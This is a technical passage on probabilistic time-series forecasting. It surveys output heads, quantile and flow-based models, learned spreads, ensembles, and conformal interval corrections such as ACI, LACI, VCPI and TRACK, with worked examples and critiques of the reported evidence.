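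Predicting a spread alongside each point forecast requires a small change to the network. A backbone turns the recent past into a list of numbers called the hidden state, and an output head turns the hidden state into forecasts. *Heads, Not Backbones* (2026) compares three heads on the same backbones, each with a hidden state of 64 numbers. The point head is a linear map from those 64 numbers to $H$ forecasts, which takes 1,040 parameters for 16 steps. A second linear map of the same size can supply 16 spreads. Spreads must be positive, so the raw output $a$ is commonly passed through the softplus function, $\log(1+e^a)$, which turns −2 into 0.13 and leaves 3 almost unchanged at 3.05. Because the hidden state depends on the recent past, the spread can change with both the forecast origin and the horizon step. Dividing errors by $\sigma_h^2$ also changes how much each date influences the fitted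 mean, which can make the point forecast better or worse, as later sections explain.

The normal distribution is only one choice. The Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails, and its NLL uses the absolute error:

$$-\log p(y) = \log 2b_h + \frac{|y-\mu_h|}{b_h}.$$

With a fixed scale $b$, minimising the Laplace negative log-likelihood is the same as minimising the MAE, so the best centre is the median. With a varying scale, the best $b_h$ for a group of similar forecasts is their mean absolute error. For errors of 1, 1 and 4, the fitted normal distribution has $\sigma = 2.45$ and the fitted Laplace distribution has $b = 2$. Their 80% intervals have similar half-widths, 3.1 for the normal and 3.2 for the Laplace, but the Laplace 99% interval is much wider, with a half-width of 9.2 compared with 6.3 for the normal.

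Tails matter most in finance. Under a normal distribution, an error beyond five standard deviations has a probability of about one in 1.7 million. Under a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, it is about one in 300. *TailDART* (2026) describes a foundation model for financial series that can output either a Student's t distribution or Johnson's $S_U$, which can also be skewed. It can also output a mixture, meaning a weighted sum of several densities:

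$$p(y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, p_k(y), \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k = 1.$$

A mixture can have two peaks, which suits a factory that is either running or idle. Its components can come from different families. *Probabilistic Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Diffusion Copulas* (2026) combines normal, Laplace and Student's t components to forecast the next financial return from the previous 14. However, a mixture requires the model to learn more outputs. With three normal components and 16 steps, the head must produce 144 numbers instead of 32.

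### Bins, quantiles and sampled paths

A designer can divide the possible values into bins and have the network output a probability for each, instead of choosing a family of densities. The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the bin that contains the outcome. If the outcome is 43, the loss is 1.20 when the bin from 40 to 50 had a probability of 0.3, and 3.00 when it had a probability of 0.05. Spreading each bin's probability evenly across its width turns the bins into a density. The NLL of this density differs from the cross-entropy only by the logarithm of the width, which is constant during training, so this is also a likelihood method, but one that leaves the shape of the density free. Adding up the bin probabilities from the lowest bin gives the quantiles. If the first two bins contain 5% and 10% of the probability, the 10% quantile lies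 halfway across the second.

Cross-entropy ignores the distance between bins. If the network gives the correct bin a probability of 0.05, the loss is the same whether the remaining probability is in neighbouring bins or distant ones, so the network has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are related. Chronos-T5 treats bins as words in a vocabulary and forecasts one step at a time, as a language model generates text. TabPFN-TS turns each date into a table row, with features such as the time of year, and predicts the missing values for future dates. Its latest version, TabPFN-TS-3, came out in May 2026, and *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) notes that it still outputs probabilities over fixed bins. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), it ranked second among foundation models on fev-bench, a set of 100 forecasting tasks, at its release.

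Most leading models now predict quantiles directly. They train on pinball losses, which are also the components of the CRPS, so their training objective is close to a measure forecasters use to judge them. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) switched to this approach because the earlier Toto's mixture of Student's t distributions, trained by NLL, became numerically unstable as the model grew. The new model predicts nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The slope of the pinball loss depends only on whether the outcome is above or below the prediction, not on the size of the miss, so an extreme value can't dominate a training step. But the slope also doesn't indicate how far the prediction has to move, so Khwaja and colleagues changed the training algorithm as well.

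A network that predicts each quantile separately may put the 20% quantile below the 10% quantile. Toto 2.0 sorts its outputs to prevent this. *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026) builds the order into the network. The model predicts the median, then adds positive steps for the higher quantiles and subtracts positive steps for the lower ones. If the median is 100 and the first two upward steps are 3 and 2, the next quantiles are 103 and 105. Timestral outputs 21 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, so it can provide a 98% interval without assuming a shape for the tails. Mistral released it in October 2026, and it ranked first on every reported measure of three public benchmarks, for both point and distribution forecasts. The leading models also differ in training data and architecture, so these rankings don't show that quantiles are the best output.

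All three designs usually describe each step separately. As with conformal intervals, the separate distributions don't determine how likely a whole path is to stay within its limits, or how uncertain a total is. The fourth design instead learns to generate complete paths. Sundial does this by flow matching, whose loss *MarkovTS* (2026) writes out for time series. Let $Y$ be the path that actually followed a training window and $Z$ a path of pure random noise. For a random number $u$ between 0 and 1, mix the two:

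$$P_u = (1-u)\,Z + u\,Y .$$

The network $v$ sees the mixture, the value of $u$ and the recent past $X$, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the real path:

$$\text{loss} = \big\| v(P_u, u, X) - (Y - Z) \big\|^2 .$$

Each forecast starts from a new draw of noise and follows the predicted directions in small steps from $u=0$ to $u=1$, which gives one possible future.

Although this loss is a squared error, it trains the model to sample possible values rather than predict their average. If the next value is equally likely to be −1 or 1, a point forecaster trained on MSE predicts 0, which never occurs. A perfectly trained flow model maps positive noise to 1 and negative noise to −1, so half its samples end at each value. TimeDiT uses diffusion, a related method that adds noise to real paths in many stages and trains a network to remove it.

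The share of sampled paths in which a hospital runs out of beds is an estimate of the chance that it will. Adding up the values in each path gives a distribution for the total. These estimates are rough if there are few paths. With 100 independent draws, the true probability of falling below the estimated 10% quantile varies around 10% from one set of draws to another, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

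### Returning the spread to the original scale

Networks learn more easily if all series have similar sizes, so most forecasters normalise the input. They subtract the window's mean $m$ and divide by its standard deviation $s$. The outputs are then in normalised units too, and the forecaster has to convert both the centre and the spread:

$$\mu = m + s\,\mu_{\text{norm}}, \qquad \sigma = s\,\sigma_{\text{norm}} .$$

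The mean $m$ shifts the centre but not the spread. Suppose a window has a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 50, and the network outputs a centre of 0.2 and a spread of 0.4. The forecast is 1,010 with a standard deviation of 20, and the 80% interval runs from 984 to 1,036. Someone who converted only the centre would get an interval from 1,009.5 to 1,010.5.

This step makes the width local even if the network outputs the same normalised spread for every window. If that spread is 0.4, the standard deviation of the forecast is 20 after this window and 4 after a calmer one with $s = 10$. But $s$ measures how much the values varied, not how hard they were to predict. A predictable pattern, such as a steep trend or a regular daily cycle, also raises $s$, so the network has to learn a smaller normalised spread for windows whose variation is regular.

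Normalisation affects the losses differently. Converting both outputs to the original scale changes the NLL only by $\log s$, which doesn't depend on the network's weights, so training is the same whether the loss is computed before or after the conversion. The conversion multiplies the pinball loss by $s$, so a series measured in millions would dominate one measured in single units. Petralia and colleagues avoid this by computing the pinball loss in normalised units.

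Toto 2.0 and Timestral also compress large values with the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm far from zero. Because this function is increasing, it preserves order, so one can convert each quantile back separately, but not a standard deviation. If the compressed interval is 1 to 3 with a median of 2, reversing the compression gives an interval from 1.2 to 10.0 with a median of 3.6. The upper side is more than twice as long as the lower, so a single spread cannot describe both.

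### Memory along the horizon

A head with a separate output for each step can vary the spread, but it doesn't connect the spread at one step to the spread at the next. In real data, high uncertainty persists across steps. A storm that makes wind power hard to predict at 3pm probably still does at 4pm. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Static Uncertainty* that heads without this connection produce jagged spreads, because they repeat the same estimation problem at each step, with different noise each time.

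The objection is weaker than the word "memoryless" suggests. A separate head still reads a summary of the whole recent past, so it can detect that a storm has begun. But nothing in its design encourages the spreads at neighbouring steps to agree. Older recurrent forecasters such as DeepAR do carry a state from one step to the next, but they must also use that state to generate the values, one step at a time.

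Wang and colleagues' answer is VolDy-VAE, which keeps a state only for the spread. It is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few random quantities, called latent variables, and reconstructs the data from them. It makes a forecast as follows:

1. Normalise the recent past and cut it into patches of 24 values.
2. Encode each patch as a normal distribution over latent variables, and draw a sample.
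3. Map the latent variables of the past patches directly to those of all the future patches.
4. Compute the means for all future steps with one head.
5. Compute the spreads with a second head, which passes a hidden state from patch to patch.

If $z_j$ stands for the latent variables of patch $j$, the spread head is

$$g_j = \mathrm{GRU}(g_{j-1}, z_j), \qquad \sigma_j = \mathrm{softplus}(W g_j + c) + \xi ,$$

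where $W$ and $c$ are learned weights and $\xi$ is a tiny constant that keeps the spread above zero. GRU stands for gated recurrent unit, a small network that decides at each patch how much of its old state to keep and how much to replace. It runs over the past patches first, and its final state there becomes its starting state for the future. A rough period at the end of the window can therefore carry over into the forecast. The memory works between patches, so a 96-step forecast has only four updates, and each one sets the spreads of 24 steps.

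The training loss applies the Gaussian NLL to both the reconstructed past and the predicted future, and adds a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution. The model outputs the means for all steps at once, so the recurrent part adds little delay. On a 720-step task, Wang and colleagues measured 0.62 seconds per sample, compared with 32.5 seconds for CSDI, a diffusion model.

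The equations reverse the normalisation for the mean but not for the spread. If they are taken literally, the network would have to estimate each window's scale from an input that no longer contains it. The equations may omit a step that the code performs.

Wang and colleagues describe the spread head as a non-linear generalisation of GARCH. GARCH(1,1) mixes the old variance and the latest squared error in fixed proportions, while a GRU mixes its old state with new information in proportions that depend on the input. For example, it might keep most of its state during a long storm and drop it when the weather clears. The GRU's inputs are latent variables instead of squared errors, so it has to learn which features of the past predict high uncertainty.

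The difference matters most over long horizons. From a single origin, a GARCH(1,1) variance forecast can only move back toward its long-run level, whereas VolDy-VAE could predict a narrow spread tonight and a wide one during tomorrow's rush hour. However, GARCH's three parameters show whether a shock will fade, and there is no such guarantee with a trained GRU.

The true spread of the noise is unknown in real data, so Wang and colleagues made an artificial series, $y_t = \sin t + \varepsilon_t$, and set the standard deviation of the noise themselves. The standard deviation jumped between 0.1 and 1.0 in one version and followed $0.5 + 0.4\cos t$ in the other, so that the spread and the mean peaked at different times. The correlation between the predicted and true standard deviations was 0.985 for the jumps and 0.999 for the smooth cycle.

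So the model can separate a changing spread from a changing mean. But correlation ignores the overall level, so a forecaster that always predicted half the true standard deviation would score 1 even though its intervals would be half the correct width. The test also doesn't compare the model with a separate head, which might have done equally well. In the smooth version, the position in the cycle determines both the mean and the spread, so a head that identified the position would need no memory. The high correlation for the jumps suggests that they also came at predictable times, since no model could predict random ones.

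Better evidence for memory comes from real data, where Wang and colleagues changed only the spread head. In four tests with horizons of 96 or 192 steps, 95% intervals from a separate head contained between 89.9% and 91.2% of outcomes. Intervals from the GRU contained between 94.1% and 94.7% and were 16% to 18% narrower. A global correction could not have produced both improvements, because widening every interval would have raised coverage but reduced sharpness. An LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, came close to the GRU. The comparison supports sharing information between neighbouring patches, but it does not show that recurrence is needed, because Wang and colleagues did not try a non-recurrent head that reads all the patches together.

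More flexible distributions didn't help. Replacing the normal distribution with a mixture worsened the CRPS from 0.277 to 0.286 on hourly data from an electricity transformer and from 0.067 to 0.071 on weather data. All versions had the same training budget and settings, which may have favoured the simplest one.

### Ranking risk without probabilities

Some users only need to know which parts of a forecast to distrust. Cheng, Lv and Hou (2026), in *CARE*, attach a small network to an existing point forecaster and train the two together. It stretches or shrinks the recent past to the length of the forecast, passes it through two convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring time steps, and produces two numbers for every variable and future step. One is a proposed correction $\delta$. The other is a gate $G$ between 0 and 1. The final forecast is

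$$\hat y = \hat y_{\text{base}} + G\,\delta',$$

where $\delta'$ is the correction after limiting its size to a tenth of the standard deviation of the base forecast over the horizon. If that standard deviation is 10 and the network proposes adding 3, the limit reduces the correction to 1, and a gate of 0.8 reduces it to 0.8.

The gate's target for each step and variable is the base forecaster's absolute error there, divided by the average absolute error over all steps and variables of the same forecast and capped at 1. Errors of 1, 1 and 4 average 2, so their targets are 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Errors of 10, 10 and 40 give the same targets. The gate therefore learns which parts of a forecast are risky relative to the rest, but not whether today's forecast as a whole is riskier than yesterday's. The total loss is the sum of the gate's squared distance from its target, the squared distance of $\delta$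 from the base forecaster's error, and the squared errors of the base and final forecasts.

Cheng and colleagues tested the gates on five datasets, using PatchTST as the base forecaster. On the Weather data, the third of points with the highest gates had 3.78 times the average absolute error of the third with the lowest. On the other four datasets, all from electricity transformers, the ratio was between 2.1 and 2.8. A randomly chosen high-error point had a higher gate than a randomly chosen low-error one 73% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for shuffled gates.

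Shuffling is a weak control. The Weather data contain 21 variables, and if some are always harder to predict than others, a fixed list of average errors by variable and step would also separate high errors from low ones. Without a comparison with such a list, it isn't clear how much the gates respond to the recent past.

A gate estimates a capped relative error, so a value of 0.8 is not a probability and does not show whether the outcome will lie within 5 units of the forecast or within 50. Cheng and colleagues do not claim that the gates are calibrated probabilities. To get an interval, a user would still have to compare the gates with the sizes of past errors.

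CARE also improves point accuracy. Averaged over eight datasets, it reduced MSE by 2.7% with PatchTST and by 3.3% with each of two other base forecasters, Mamba and DLinear. These gains come from a correction that the network adds to the base forecast, so they don't show that uncertainty estimation itself improves accuracy. The loss doesn't include a predicted spread, and nothing gives noisy dates less weight. The gate lets through more of the correction where the predicted error is larger.

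The gate's training matters to the gain. When Cheng and colleagues removed the gate's separate loss, the improvement in MSE mostly or entirely disappeared on three of the five datasets. But removing the loss for the correction had a similar effect on the same datasets. Across the five datasets, the better the gates separated high errors from low ones, the smaller the reduction in MSE, from 2.7% on the dataset with the weakest separation to 1.3% on Weather. Cheng and colleagues did not test a version that trains the gate but never adds the correction, which would be needed to credit the gain to uncertainty estimation.

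### Doubt about the model

To estimate doubt about the model itself, which a learned spread mostly leaves out, one can train several networks from different random starting points and see how far they disagree. This is a deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed in 2017. If each of $M$ networks predicts a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$, the variance of the combined forecast is

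$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sigma_i^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(\mu_i - \bar\mu)^2 ,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. In the first section's example of an uncertain coefficient, two networks that had learned 0.7 and 0.9 would reproduce the extra variance calculated there. The drawback is cost, since five networks take about five times as much computation to train and run.

Petralia and colleagues point out that a single network can learn some of this uncertainty if it trains on series from many different processes. Several of these processes could have produced the same recent past, so the best prediction averages over the plausible ones, and its spread includes the uncertainty about which is right. The spread therefore depends on the choice of training series. Too many erratic series lead to wide intervals even for a regular series, and too few make the model overconfident.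 Ensembles have a similar weakness, because networks trained on the same data can make similar but wrong predictions for a series unlike any in that data.

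## The case for correcting intervals locally after training

Local correction after training adjusts a forecaster's intervals from date to date, using observed outcomes to check whether earlier intervals were wide enough. These checks can show that the network's predicted spread is wrong for a new series, which users cannot learn from its training. A small procedure outside the forecaster makes the adjustments, and the forecaster itself stays frozen, as it does under a global correction.

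### Adjusting the level after each outcome

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, is the starting point for many of these methods. In split conformal prediction, a fixed miss rate $\alpha$ determines which past error becomes the half-width. ACI replaces it with a working level $\alpha_t$ and updates that level after each outcome:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

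Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the outcome fell outside its interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $\gamma$ is the step size. A lower level gives a wider interval. The point forecast doesn't change.

Suppose the target miss rate is 0.2 and the step size is 0.005. A miss lowers the level by 0.004 and a hit raises it by 0.001, so the two balance when there are four hits for every miss, which is 80% coverage. The steps are small. Ten straight misses, which would have a chance of about one in ten million if each interval missed independently 20% of the time, only take the level from 0.20 to 0.16. With normal errors, that widens the interval by about 10%. If the standard deviation of the errors had doubled, the interval would need to widen by 100%. (Most versions also add new errors to the pool that sets the half-width, but ten large errors among a few hundred make only a modest difference.)

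ACI's guarantee comes from adding up the updates. After $t$ outcomes,

$$\text{average miss rate} - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1 - \alpha_{t+1}}{\gamma\, t}.$$

The level can't move far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the interval is infinitely wide and always contains the outcome, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. The numerator therefore stays bounded while the denominator grows, so the average miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of outcomes. In the example, the gap is at most 16 percentage points after 1,000 outcomes and 1.6 points after 10,000.

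This long-run guarantee has some value because networks can be badly calibrated even on average. On nine energy datasets with a 90% target, Sanchela and Anand found that the raw intervals from a recurrent network covered between 43% and 92% of outcomes. Adding ACI brought coverage to between 88% and 91%. The comparison does not include a fixed conformal correction, which might have achieved much of the same improvement.

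But the guarantee doesn't extend to short periods. Sanchela and Anand apply the same sum to a window of $w$ outcomes and get the same equation, with $w$ in place of $t$ and the levels at the start and end of the window. So coverage in a window can be very poor even if the level changes little. If 10 of a day's 24 hourly outcomes fall outside their intervals, the level drops from 0.20 to 0.174, and with normal errors the next interval is only 6% wider. A larger step size speeds up the response but makes it erratic. With a step size of 0.1, three misses in a row lower the level from 0.20 to −0.04, which makes the next interval infinite. Two later variants, AgACI and DtACI, run several step sizes side by side and combine the results.

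Multi-step forecasts make the problem worse, because feedback on step $h$ arrives $h$ steps late. Suppose a river becomes harder to predict today. Once today's forecast is issued, the 16-step intervals for the next 16 days are fixed, so the first one that can reflect tomorrow's outcome is for 17 days from today. The delay also causes overshooting, because each of those 16 intervals can still miss and lower the level, even if the newest intervals are already wide enough.

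### Giving more weight to misses in bad stretches

ACI treats an isolated miss like one in the middle of a run of failures. Locally adaptive conformal inference (LACI), Sanchela and Anand's proposed improvement, replaces the latest miss in the update with a weighted average of past misses:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\Big(\alpha - \sum_{s \le t} w_s\, \mathrm{err}_s\Big), \qquad w_s = \frac{0.95^{\,t-s} L_s}{\sum_{k \le t} 0.95^{\,t-k} L_k}.$$

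The local error $L_s$ is the amount by which coverage over the 24 outcomes up to date $s$ fell short of the target, or zero if it didn't. With a 90% target, three misses in 24 give a local error of 0.025 and six give 0.15, so a miss in the second case counts six times as much as an equally recent miss in the first. With only one or two misses, the local error is zero and they have no weight.

The level settles when the weighted miss rate equals the target. Since the weights are larger in stretches with many misses, the ordinary miss rate should be below the target, and LACI's intervals should contain the true value more often than intended overall. Sanchela and Anand prove long-run coverage for a version that weights misses only by how recent they are, but not for LACI itself. Their argument that LACI corrects more strongly applies when nearly all misses come at times of above-average local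 error, whereas 61% did on the energy data.

The first test of LACI used an artificial series whose noise level jumped at known dates. Over the 180 outcomes after each of three jumps, ACI's intervals covered 70% to 72% and LACI's covered 86%, but LACI's were 26% to 38% wider. Both methods used a step size of 0.001, which was too small for ACI to adjust quickly to the jumps.

The nine energy datasets cover six wind series from Germany and China, two solar plants in India and a hydropower station in Bangladesh. All forecasts were one step ahead, and the networks received a little extra training every six steps, so they weren't frozen. With a recurrent network, the share of 24-outcome windows that reached 90% coverage rose from 61% under ACI to 72% under LACI. LACI also had the highest share on every dataset with two other network types.

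However, LACI's intervals with the recurrent network were also wider than ACI's on all nine datasets, by between 4% and 57%, and their overall coverage was mostly 92% to 94%. If misses were independent, raising overall coverage from 90% to 93% would by itself increase the share of adequate windows from 56% to 77%. The study doesn't include the obvious control, ACI with a 93% target, so one can't tell how much of the gain comes from widening the intervals that needed it and how much from widening all of them.

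Sanchela and Anand also estimated operating costs for a power company. Their formula adds €200 per unit of local error (€20 for an hour when local coverage is 10 percentage points short) and €0.10 per unit of interval width for holding reserve capacity. On six of the eight datasets they report, LACI had the lowest cost, 15% to 57% below ACI's.

The savings depend heavily on the units of each dataset. At the two Chinese wind sites, the intervals are only about 0.3 units wide, so reserve costs about three cents an hour and widening the intervals adds almost nothing. LACI's largest savings came from these sites. At the one solar plant in the cost comparison, where the intervals are about 800 units wide, LACI cost 7% more than ACI. The comparison omits the other solar plant, where applying the formula to the reported averages gives about €485 an hour for ACI and €752 for LACI. A company using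 its own prices for shortfalls and reserve could easily rank the methods differently.

LACI changes only the ends of the intervals, so it leaves the point forecast alone.

### Moving the centre of the interval

Sometimes the interval is centred in the wrong place. *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting* (Lade, J. and Kumar, 2026) describes a regression model that is not retrained after the level of a series shifts by 5. Its errors then average 3.99, with a standard deviation of about 1. To contain 90% of outcomes, a symmetric interval around the forecast has to extend more than 5 units in both directions, even though outcomes almost never fall below the forecast.

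Their method keeps a separate working level, a separate store of the latest 200 errors and a separate bias estimate $b$ for each horizon step. It works as follows at each step:

1. When an outcome arrives, store the signed error $e$ and apply the usual ACI update.
2. Update the bias estimate to $0.95\,b + 0.05\,e$.
3. Subtract $b$ from every stored error, and find the half-width from the absolute values of the results.
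4. Centre the new interval on the point forecast plus $b$.

To avoid responding to noise, the method uses $b$ only if its absolute value exceeds half the median absolute deviation of the stored errors. For normally distributed errors, that threshold is about a third of a standard deviation.

In the regression example, ACI's intervals had an average width of 8.67. Correcting the bias reduced this to 5.50 at the same coverage, while a forecaster who knew the exact bias would have needed only 3.43. Part of the remaining gap comes from errors stored before the shift, because subtracting a bias of 4 turns an old error of 0 into −4. These false large errors keep the interval wide until they make up less than about a tenth of the stored errors, which can take up to 180 dates.

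Lade and colleagues tested the method at steps 1, 5, 12 and 24 with two forecasters, the regression model and a random walk, which always predicts the latest value. They used the Winkler score, for which lower is better. On artificial series whose level and noise both shifted, the score fell by 32% for the regression model and rose by 0.5% for the random walk. When only the noise changed, or neither changed, the average scores were almost the same as ACI's.

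Late feedback also causes a problem for the random walk, which adapts to a new level at once and so needs no lasting correction. When the level shifts by 5, the 24-step forecasts issued before the shift for times after it miss by about 5 on average. After 24 such errors, the bias estimate has reached about 3.5, and the method adds this to new forecasts that were already at the right level.

On real data the results were worse. The Winkler score rose by 6% on household electricity use, 8% on transformer temperatures and 15% on weather. Lade and colleagues call these increases statistically insignificant, but they had only eight runs per dataset and tested for improvement, so they could hardly have detected harm. They attribute the losses to noise in the bias estimate, which was eight times as variable at step 12 as at step 1 on the weather data. The threshold is expected to give few false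 alarms if errors are independent, but 12-step errors from neighbouring dates share most of their noise. None of the real series had a known level shift, so the method has been tested only in simulations on the case it was designed for.

This is the only method in this section that deliberately changes the interval's centre, and a forecaster could use the new centre as the point forecast. With a bias of 4 and an error variance of 1, doing so would reduce the MSE from 17 to about 1. With no bias and no threshold, noise in $b$ would increase the MSE by about 2.6% if errors were independent. Lade and colleagues did not report point accuracy.

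### Forecasting the size of the next error

All the methods so far reduce each outcome to a hit or a miss when they update the level. Volatility-corrected prediction intervals (VCPI), which Cho and Matteson developed, use the size of the error instead. For each horizon step, the method does the following:

1. Summarise the quantiles of each forecast by a single spread $\hat\sigma$, by finding the normal distribution around the point forecast that fits them best.
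2. Divide each of the latest 256 errors by the spread that the forecaster had predicted for it.
3. Fit a GARCH model to these standardised errors, and use it to forecast a correction factor $s$ for the target date.
4. Multiply the new forecast's $\hat\sigma$ by $s$, and use the result to set the interval's width.

The method leaves the point forecast unchanged. It uses the last fifth of the 256 errors to choose among three kinds of GARCH model and between a normal distribution and a skewed one with heavy tails.

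Suppose a model predicts 100 with a spread of 10, so its 80% interval extends 12.8 to each side, and the outcome is 130. The standardised error is 3. With the GARCH parameters from the first section and a prior variance of 1, the next variance is 2.6. If the model predicts the same spread again, the half-width grows to 20.7. After an outcome of 113, just outside the interval, it would grow to 13.7. ACI with a step size of 0.005 would widen it to 12.9 in both cases. If the model had predicted a spread of 30 before the outcome of 130, the standardised error would have been 1 and GARCH would have made no correction. GARCH therefore only has to capture the changes in uncertainty that the forecaster missed.

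Cho and Matteson prove a limited version of this advantage over quantile tracking, a relative of ACI that moves the half-width itself by a fixed amount after each hit or miss. If the scale of the errors jumps by enough, and the first error afterwards is close to the new standard deviation, the next GARCH interval is very likely to be closer to the correct width than the quantile-tracking interval. The result covers only that interval, and an unusually small first error would not widen the GARCH interval much.

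Their experiments used three foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5) and four daily series: bicycle hires in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena and the flow of the Colorado River. They computed the coverage of nominal 80% intervals in every run of 100 consecutive forecasts and took the root mean squared gap from 80%. For example, if coverage alternated between 70% and 90%, the gap would be 10 points, even though coverage would average exactly 80%. The table gives their results in percentage points, averaged over the three models.

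| Series | Steps | Model's own intervals | ACI | Quantile tracking | VCPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle hires | 1–4 | 7.8 | 10.4 | 10.1 | 4.9 |
| | 9–16 | 8.9 | 11.1 | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| Electricity demand | 1–4 | 8.8 | 15.5 | 12.1 | 5.2 |
| | 9–16 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 13.7 | 7.4 |
| Nitrogen dioxide | 1–4 | 8.1 | 15.6 | 9.9 | 6.4 |
| | 9–16 | 9.5 | 17.4 | 11.4 | 9.5 |
| Colorado River | 1–4 | 10.1 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 6.1 |
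| | 9–16 | 17.3 | 22.3 | 20.7 | 11.2 |

VCPI had the smallest gap everywhere except at the later steps for nitrogen dioxide, where it equalled the uncorrected models. It did this without widening every interval. On the Colorado River at steps 1 to 4, VCPI and ACI both had coverage close to 80%, but VCPI's median interval was 24% to 37% narrower. On the bicycle data, VCPI's coverage was slightly too high, at 82% to 85%.

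ACI and quantile tracking were worse than no correction in every row, even though their average coverage was mostly close to 80%. This is probably because both based their interval widths on the sizes of past errors and ignored the changing spread that the models had predicted. A local correction can make local coverage worse if it discards local information in the forecast.

The two methods might also have done better with other settings. When Cho and Matteson doubled the step size for quantile tracking, the method beat VCPI on nitrogen dioxide in eight of nine combinations of model and horizon range, but it remained well behind on the other three series. For both methods, the gap was still shrinking at the largest step size in the study, so their best step sizes may be larger.

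SPCI, which fits a random forest to recent errors, is a more flexible way to predict error sizes than GARCH, but it did worse. It covered only 68% to 71% of outcomes at the later forecast steps on the Colorado River data. With 256 errors to learn from, a model with few parameters has an advantage.

VCPI is less reliable at long horizons and high coverage levels. With a 95% target, its intervals covered 88% to 89% of Colorado River values at steps 9 to 16, so they missed more than twice as often as intended. Quantile tracking covered 94% to 95% of those values, but its median intervals were about four to six times as wide. For electricity demand, VCPI covered 90% to 92% of values at the same steps.

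Cho and Matteson give two reasons. The first is that most of a GARCH model's response to a recent shock has faded by step 16, as the first section showed. The second is that a 95% interval depends on the tails of the distribution, which are hard to estimate. The foundation models output no quantiles beyond 10% and 90%, so the tails come entirely from the fitted distribution. Of 256 errors, only about six should lie beyond each end of a 95% interval. Neighbouring errors at step 16 also overlap, so the 256 errors contain far less information than 256 independent errors would.

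### Learning from similar cases

GARCH and the ACI family rely on recent errors, but older ones may be more relevant. A heatwave in July may have more in common with last year's heatwave than with the mild week before it. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026) therefore presents TRACK, a method that weights past errors by how similar their circumstances are to the present. TRACK needs covariates that describe each case, such as temperature or time of day. The closer a past error's covariates are to the current ones, the more weight it gets. The interval then comes from the weighted quantiles of the errors.

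Suppose a forecaster of bicycle hires uses temperature as the only covariate. A past day that differs from today by $d$ degrees gets the weight $1-(d/10)^2$, or zero if $d$ is 10 or more. The record contains five days:

| Temperature | Absolute error | Weight if today is 30° | Weight if today is 10° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 500 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 28° | 600 | 0.96 | 0 |
| 25° | 300 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 12° | 100 | 0 | 0.96 |
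| 8° | 150 | 0 | 0.96 |

The half-width of an 80% interval is the error at which the weights, added up from the smallest error upwards, reach 80% of the total. It is 600 on the hot day and 150 on the cold one. Without weights, it would be 500 on both.

This example uses absolute errors, as one variant of TRACK does. The main version uses signed errors and finds the two ends of the interval separately. If most errors in similar cases were positive, both ends move up, so the interval may no longer be centred on the point forecast. Neither version changes the point forecast.

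He and Yang simulated series of 5,000 values with two covariates, each between 0 and 1, and at each date refitted a simple regression on the latest 100 values. In one setting, the standard deviation of the noise was $0.5 + 3x_1x_2$, so it ranged from 0.5 to 3.5. The table shows coverage of one-step 90% intervals by region, where "low" means below the middle of the range.

| Covariates | ACI | TRACK |
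|---|---|---|
| Both low | 99.5% | 89.9% |
| First high, second low | 94.6% | 90.0% |
| First low, second high | 94.7% | 90.0% |
| Both high | 71.4% | 89.3% |

Overall coverage was 90% for both methods, and TRACK's intervals were 10% narrower on average. When the noise was the same everywhere, TRACK had no advantage over ACI but performed only slightly worse, with 89.4% coverage and intervals of almost the same width.

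This setting suits TRACK unusually well because the two covariates are exactly the ones that determine the noise. They change at random from one date to the next, so recent misses don't help predict the next error and ACI has nothing to adapt to. In many real series, the cause of high uncertainty is unknown but lasts for days, so recent errors may be a better guide than any covariate. Still, He and Yang report better coverage across covariate regions on hourly wind power and bicycle demand, with intervals of competitive width.

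Similar cases also become scarcer as the number of covariates grows. If "similar" means in the same fifth of each covariate's range, and cases are evenly spread, then one covariate leaves about 1,000 of 5,000 past errors, two leave 200 and five leave one or two. He and Yang suggest using only a few important covariates for the weights while keeping the full set for the point forecast. TRACK also gives old and new errors the same weight if their circumstances are equally similar. This does no harm if the series is stationary, as He and Yang's theory assumes. But if hot days have become harder to predict over the years, the old errors make the interval too narrow.

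The forecaster could supply the measure of similarity. Some networks consist of several specialised parts, called experts, and a gate that sets how much each contributes to a forecast. If the gate gives two experts weights of 0.8 and 0.2 today, a past date with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 is more similar to today than one with 0.1 and 0.9. Dates can then be compared using two numbers instead of a long list of covariates. But a gate trained to reduce point errors may group dates by expected value rather than by uncertainty, so dates with similar weights could still have errors of very different sizes.

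For multi-step forecasts, TRACK can also aim to cover the whole path. It reduces the errors $e_1, \dots, e_H$ of a path to one score,

$$R = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{e_h^2}{S_h},$$

where $S_h$ is the average squared error at step $h$ over recent dates. Dividing by $S_h$ stops the later steps from dominating, and it lets the region grow after a volatile period. If the recent averages are 1, 1.64 and 2.05 and a path's errors are 1, −2 and 1, the score is 1.31. The method takes the weighted quantile of past scores as a cutoff and accepts every path that scores below it.

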